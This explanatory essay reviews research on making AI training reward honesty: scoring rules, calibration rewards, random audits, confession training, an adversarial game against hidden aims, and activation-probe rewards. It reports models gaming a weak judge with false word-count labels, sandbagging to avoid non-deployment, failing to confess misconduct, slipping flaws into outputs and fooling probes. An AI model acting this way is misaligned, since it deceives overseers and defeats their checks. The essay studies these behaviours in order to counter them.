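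Each model in the experiment on Claude learned from different data, so the experiment does not show a tie under one training objective. It also measured blackmail and sabotage more than honesty. It is relevant to the evidence that developers collect after training, because two models can earn the same score on one test and behave differently on the next. The experiment used much more capable models than the others did, though Kutasov and colleagues note that their audits cover a limited set of failures.

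Another gap bears more directly on honesty. Models trained on documents about Claude's constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. A model can learn such documents as facts about a character called Claude without adopting the character's beliefs as its own. Adding conversations in which the assistant answered in line with the constitution didn't close the gap, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

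## Can the objective be changed so that honesty is strictly best?

A good starting point can lead training to the honest solution, but the rewards remain tied. Developers can also change the rewards. Strictly proper scoring rules make honesty strictly best when the evaluator later learns the right answer. Prover-estimator debate can make honesty best by a small margin, and peer prediction can make it strictly best if most participants are honest. Other changes to the objective break only some of the ties and usually have drawbacks.

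### Penalising wrong answers more than "I don't know"

Many tests give a model 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that "I don't know" then never scores better on average than a guess. A guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0. The two tie only if the model is certain that its guess is wrong. Even if the model guesses the date it thinks most likely, stating that date without a caveat misrepresents how sure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers this way.

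Their remedy is to tell the model in each question to answer only if it is more than a fraction *t* confident. A wrong answer then costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" still earns 0. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Required confidence | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
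|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The paper gives the penalty for a 75% confidence threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model would score better by answering whenever it was more than 67% sure.

Kalai and colleagues propose this rule for tests rather than for training. In training, a high penalty can make a model claim ignorance of things it knows. Bottman and Oblomkov used similar penalties with a small model that was right on 70.1% of the school mathematics problems it answered. If a model with that accuracy can't tell easy problems from hard ones, answering is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. Their model kept answering under a penalty of about 3. Under a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of new problems in both runs. A model that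 recognised its easy problems would have kept answering them.

The rule also leaves a tie above the threshold. When the required confidence is 75%, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer, and the reward doesn't depend on how certain they sound.

### Rewarding stated confidence

To break that tie, the reward has to depend on how confident the model says it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a confidence *q* with every answer. They gave it 1 point for a right answer and then added the Brier score. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average is

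*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero only when the model states its true confidence. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The extra point for a right answer removes the incentive to answer wrong on purpose. Under the Brier score alone, a model that is 70% sure of its best answer and says so averages −0.21. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero. With the extra point, the honest answer averages 0.49 and the deliberate mistake still gets 0. Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score. A logarithmic score has no lower limit, and a model that is 50% sure would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the deliberate mistake would again score higher.

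This reward is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, which keeps the threshold for answering at *t*. If the evaluator picks *t* at random between 0 and 1, a model that answers whenever *q* exceeds *t* earns, on average, exactly half the reward from the formula above. Varying the threshold between questions would therefore also encourage a model to reveal its confidence, even if it never states a number.

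Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed at least one of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| | Accuracy on the trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
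|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward had little effect on accuracy, but the model's responses grew from 92 to 249 tokens on average, mostly because it discussed its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip that discussion, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error rose only to 0.09.

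A calibration error of 0.03 overstates how well the trained model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A model that claimed 62% confidence in every answer would have almost no calibration error on the trained task, and its average squared error would be about 0.235. The trained model's was 0.21, only a little better. It also remained overconfident on unfamiliar questions. When it gave several answers that couldn't all be right, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

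The reward still relies on someone knowing the right answer, so an honest model and an evaluation simulator earn the same reward on questions that nobody can mark, as they do under other proper scoring rules.

### Occasional deeper checks

An evaluator who can't afford to investigate every answer can investigate some of them. Suppose that a lie and the truth earn the same reward under ordinary marking. The evaluator checks each answer with probability *q*, a check exposes a lie with probability *d*, and she then deducts a fine *L*. A lie now earns less than the truth by an average of

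*q* × *d* × *L*.

In the example of the damp flat, an evaluator might send a surveyor to 5% of the flats (*q*). If the surveyor finds the damp 80% of the time (*d*) and a detected lie loses 10 points (*L*), honesty earns 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 points more on average. If a check also mistakes an honest answer for a lie with probability *f*, the margin shrinks to *q* × (*d* − *f*) × *L*. A surveyor who does no better than chance (*d* = *f*) therefore gives honesty no advantage, however large the penalty.

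When dishonesty already earns more, the margin added for honesty has to exceed the difference. In Bottman and Oblomkov's code task, one model produced a valid counterexample for 73.5% of the bugs it reported. If a valid counterexample and an unchecked "correct" both earn 1 point, calling a buggy program correct earns an average of 0.265 points more than reporting the bug. Developers could offset this by running a full set of hidden tests on a random share of the "correct" verdicts and penalizing the wrong ones. They would have to test about 27% of the verdicts with a penalty of 1 point, or just over 5% with a penalty of 5 points. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't try this. Too large a penalty might make models reject working programs, as too large a reward for "buggy" did in their experiments.

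Checking rarely and penalizing heavily gives a much noisier signal than checking often and penalizing lightly, even when the average penalty is the same. For example, a 30% chance of losing 1 point and a 0.3% chance of losing 100 points both reduce the average reward for a lie by 0.3 points. With the rarer penalty, developers would need about 140 times as many lies to measure the margin between honest and dishonest answers equally precisely.

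In the usual version of GRPO, a larger fine may not help, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one of eight otherwise equal answers gets a fine, its advantage is −2.65 whether the fine is 1 point or 100. Developers who use this version have to increase the number of checks or stop dividing by the standard deviation.

The checks must also be unpredictable. If the surveyor only visits ground-floor flats, a model that detects this pattern can lie about the upper floors without penalty, even though the *average* margin over all the flats is positive.

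On some questions no check can settle the truth, so *d* is zero and so is the margin, whatever the values of *q* and *L*. This happens with the vault's camera if the thief uses a trick that nobody understands. As with harder training questions, a model that predicts the result of the most thorough available check still earns the same reward as an honest one.

### A separate reward for admitting misconduct

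Checking an answer is easier if the model points out where to look. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward the model for doing so. After the model answers, it is prompted to write a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that has cheated can therefore keep any reward it got by cheating and get more by admitting it.

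Ordinary reinforcement learning gives no such reason to admit a failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to admissions when the reward doesn't score them. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to acknowledge its failures on arithmetic puzzles, then trained it 20 times with a reward for solving the puzzles, changing only the random seed between runs. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures.

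Much smaller differences could also change the result. In one test, Feng and colleagues saved a run halfway through and continued it ten times, changing only the later random samples. The resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures, the widest range in eight such tests. The reward did not determine how often a model admitted failure, so the rate depended on chance differences in training.

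Admissions can also become less common because they share a reward with the failed answer. The algorithm makes the whole low-scoring response less likely, including the sentence that admits the failure. When Feng and colleagues shielded that sentence from the update in three pairs of runs, admissions rose by an average of 19 percentage points. Larger follow-up experiments didn't show that shielding it reliably made the runs more alike. A penalty for moving away from the starting model on failed answers did make runs reliably more alike, but it lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter models' performance on the puzzles. Such a penalty can only preserve a habit of admitting failure that the starting model already has.

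Confession training gives admissions their own reward, but the judge that assigns it can also make mistakes. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they still expect honesty to earn more. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, so cheating earns more. In the confession, the model might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge by denying that it cheated. But it can instead point to the line of code where it cheated, which the judge can easily verify. If this convinces the judge more than half the time, the honest confession earns more.

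The assumption is that the truth is easier to tell and verify than a lie. This is most plausible for deliberate misconduct, because a model that knows what it did can produce the evidence. In the damp flat example, a confession could quote the surveyor's report that the answer left out. The evaluator would no longer have to guess, and mentioning the damp would no longer earn the same reward as omitting it.

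OpenAI tested the idea by using a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. During training, the judge became worse at spotting these failures, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. The same judge was therefore good enough for rewarding confessions but not answers, as the argument predicts. However, a wrong word count is unusually easy to verify once someone has pointed it out.

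In a wider set of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Read literally, that figure is a share of all cases, so it also depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model had broken its instructions in only a tenth of cases, it would have failed to confess to 44% of its violations. OpenAI found that most of the missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. A model that sincerely denies a mistake it hasn't noticed is being honest, even though its denial is false.

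Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to state clearly that this had made it fail an objective. The exception was a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model read that the developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. On this test, it seemed to confess less well after training. In most of the failed confessions, it admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. The researchers call these borderline cases. But a motive is harder to prove than a wrong answer, so one would also expect the reward to be weakest here.

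Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four traits that nobody had trained them to show, such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5–20% of the questions about each trait, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. These rates come from only 40 questions per trait, and none of the models had gone through OpenAI's procedure, but the false confessions show why a judge shouldn't reward every admission.

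*Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that confession training could in theory also make the model's ordinary answers worse, because it changes the same parameters that produce them. The paper instead puts the honest persona in a small add-on to the network, which is switched off while the main model answers.

If the judge can't verify either an admission or a denial, both may still earn the same reward. A confession also covers a particular set of questions, and Barak and colleagues note that a model might answer all of them honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

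### Honest answers that serve another aim

Even a reward that detects every lie leaves the model with choices about what to say. *Unexploitable search*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a model that uses these choices to pursue an aim of its own over many queries. For example, researchers might regularly ask it which experiments to run next. It could give sound advice each time but never mention something important they had overlooked. This is the exploitable search problem, which the post limits to *low-stakes* settings, where no single answer can cause a disaster.

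One commenter on the post argued that this example often isn't a tie. If the researchers would recognise the omission once someone pointed it out, they could compare the advice with a version that includes the missing information and reward the better one. This doesn't cover flaws too subtle for people to recognise even with an explanation, or plans whose steps look harmless one at a time.

A model that chose at random among equally good answers couldn't pursue such a plan. An entropy bonus encourages random choices, but it also rewards trivial variation. A model could earn the bonus by varying a program's variable names while putting the same security flaw in every version. The post therefore proposes a game between the model, called Alice, and an opponent called Bob.

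1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output without having seen the test.
3. If the test doesn't flag her output, Alice wins.
4. If the test does flag it, Bob wins provided that he can produce an output with a similar reward that passes.

Bob's test only has to detect that Alice avoids some of the good options, so it can work without identifying anything harmful. Suppose four versions of a program earn the highest reward, and Alice always chooses the one with a security flaw. Bob can pick a test that passes only one of the other three and win every time. If she chooses each version 25% of the time, she wins a quarter of the games whichever version Bob's test passes. If she chooses one version only 10% of the time, Bob can pass that one alone and reduce her chance of winning to 10%. With unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium is for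 Alice to choose evenly among all the highest-reward outputs and for Bob to pass one of them at random.

To argue that random choice leads to safety, the post adds a *symmetric solutions assumption* that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar reward. This is reasonable if a bad output is usually a good one with a small, removable flaw. The post concludes that at least half of Alice's outputs will then be good. That conclusion requires a different good output for each bad one. If nine flawed versions surround a single clean one, choosing evenly among the ten gives a flawed version 90% of the time.

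Whether one half is good enough depends on how many flawed programs a scheme needs. If it needs the same kind of flaw in 20 separate programs, and Alice is equally likely to choose a clean or a flawed version of each, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a flaw in any one of the 20 is enough, it almost always succeeds.

The best possible entropy bonus would also make a model choose evenly among all good outputs, but in practice a model is unlikely to reach that point. The post suggests restricting Bob to tests that he can describe in a short prompt, in the hope of making the game easier. Bob could use a short prompt to ask for advice that draws on a particular paper, but not to describe an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice wouldn't have to randomise the names.

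The main objection in the comments is that a small set of tests could encourage harmful output. Suppose Bob has one test that flags harmful outputs and another that flags harmless ones. If Alice is always harmless, Bob chooses the second test and wins. Her best strategy is therefore to be harmful half the time, even if she would otherwise never have been harmful.

The post's defender replied that Bob would normally have many tests, most of them about details unrelated to safety. If one in 100 equally good outputs is harmful and Alice chooses evenly among them, she produces a harmful one 1% of the time. The commenter answered that this again assumes the ideal random choice that the small set of tests was meant to replace. The defender agreed that the restricted game is significantly different, and doubted that it would keep the *total* probability of flaws such as back doors low. The more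 modest aim is to make it hard for Alice to serve the same hidden goal every time.

The commenter preferred to keep the model close to human behaviour. Developers would have people continue the AI's partly finished outputs as safely and effectively as they can, train a second model to imitate those continuations, and penalise the AI for departing from that model. This is the KL penalty with a human imitator as the reference model, so at the optimum the AI would produce equally rewarded outputs in the same proportions as the imitator. For example, if people would leave a particular flaw in one program out of 1,000, the AI would too.

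This method needs a steady supply of human work, and the defender objected that it may hold back models that are more capable than people. It is also a weak way to train honesty because people leave things out too, so a model trained to imitate estate agents would probably not tell a buyer that a house has damp.

A reply in the comments suggests testing the game on a model that has first learned to write insecure code, to see whether the rate of security flaws returns to normal. If it did, that would be good evidence that the game helps, but the game makes the tied answers harder to exploit without making the most helpful honest answer strictly best.

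### Rewards that look inside the model

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and only their activations can distinguish them. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result applies to training that depends on behaviour alone, so it doesn't rule out a reward that also uses activations.

Suppose a probe finds that the model considers it 90% likely that the wall is damp. The developers could reduce the reward for each answer by the probability the model gives to that answer being false, as measured by the probe. An answer denying the damp would then lose 0.9 points and one reporting it would lose 0.1, so the honest answer would score 0.8 higher. The main advantage over an audit is that the evaluator never has to see the wall, so this could work even where no outside check can settle the truth.

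The model has two ways to avoid the larger deduction, however. It can report the damp, or it can keep denying it while its activations change until the probe reads 10% instead of 90%. Either way, it loses 0.1 points. Honesty now earns more than lying that the probe detects, but the same as lying that the probe can't detect. Training might still favour honesty if it is easier to learn than fooling the probe, which is another question of inductive bias.

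A probe can fail even when nothing rewards fooling it. After Bottman and Oblomkov's logic models collapsed into bluffing, a penalty based on their probe's original cutoff would have caught only about 2–45% of the bluffs. In the models that ended up honest, the same cutoff was right 91–99.6% of the time. Refitting the probe regularly might help, but developers would need questions with known answers, and easy questions may not be enough.

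Developers can avoid this pressure by keeping the probe out of the reward and using it only to examine the finished model. The probe then remains more trustworthy as evidence, but honest and dishonest answers still earn the same reward during training.

Evidence from inside models is becoming more important because their written output reveals less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A monitor that misses some lies can still be useful because people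 can investigate the ones it catches, but if it supplied the reward, training would reinforce the lies it missed.
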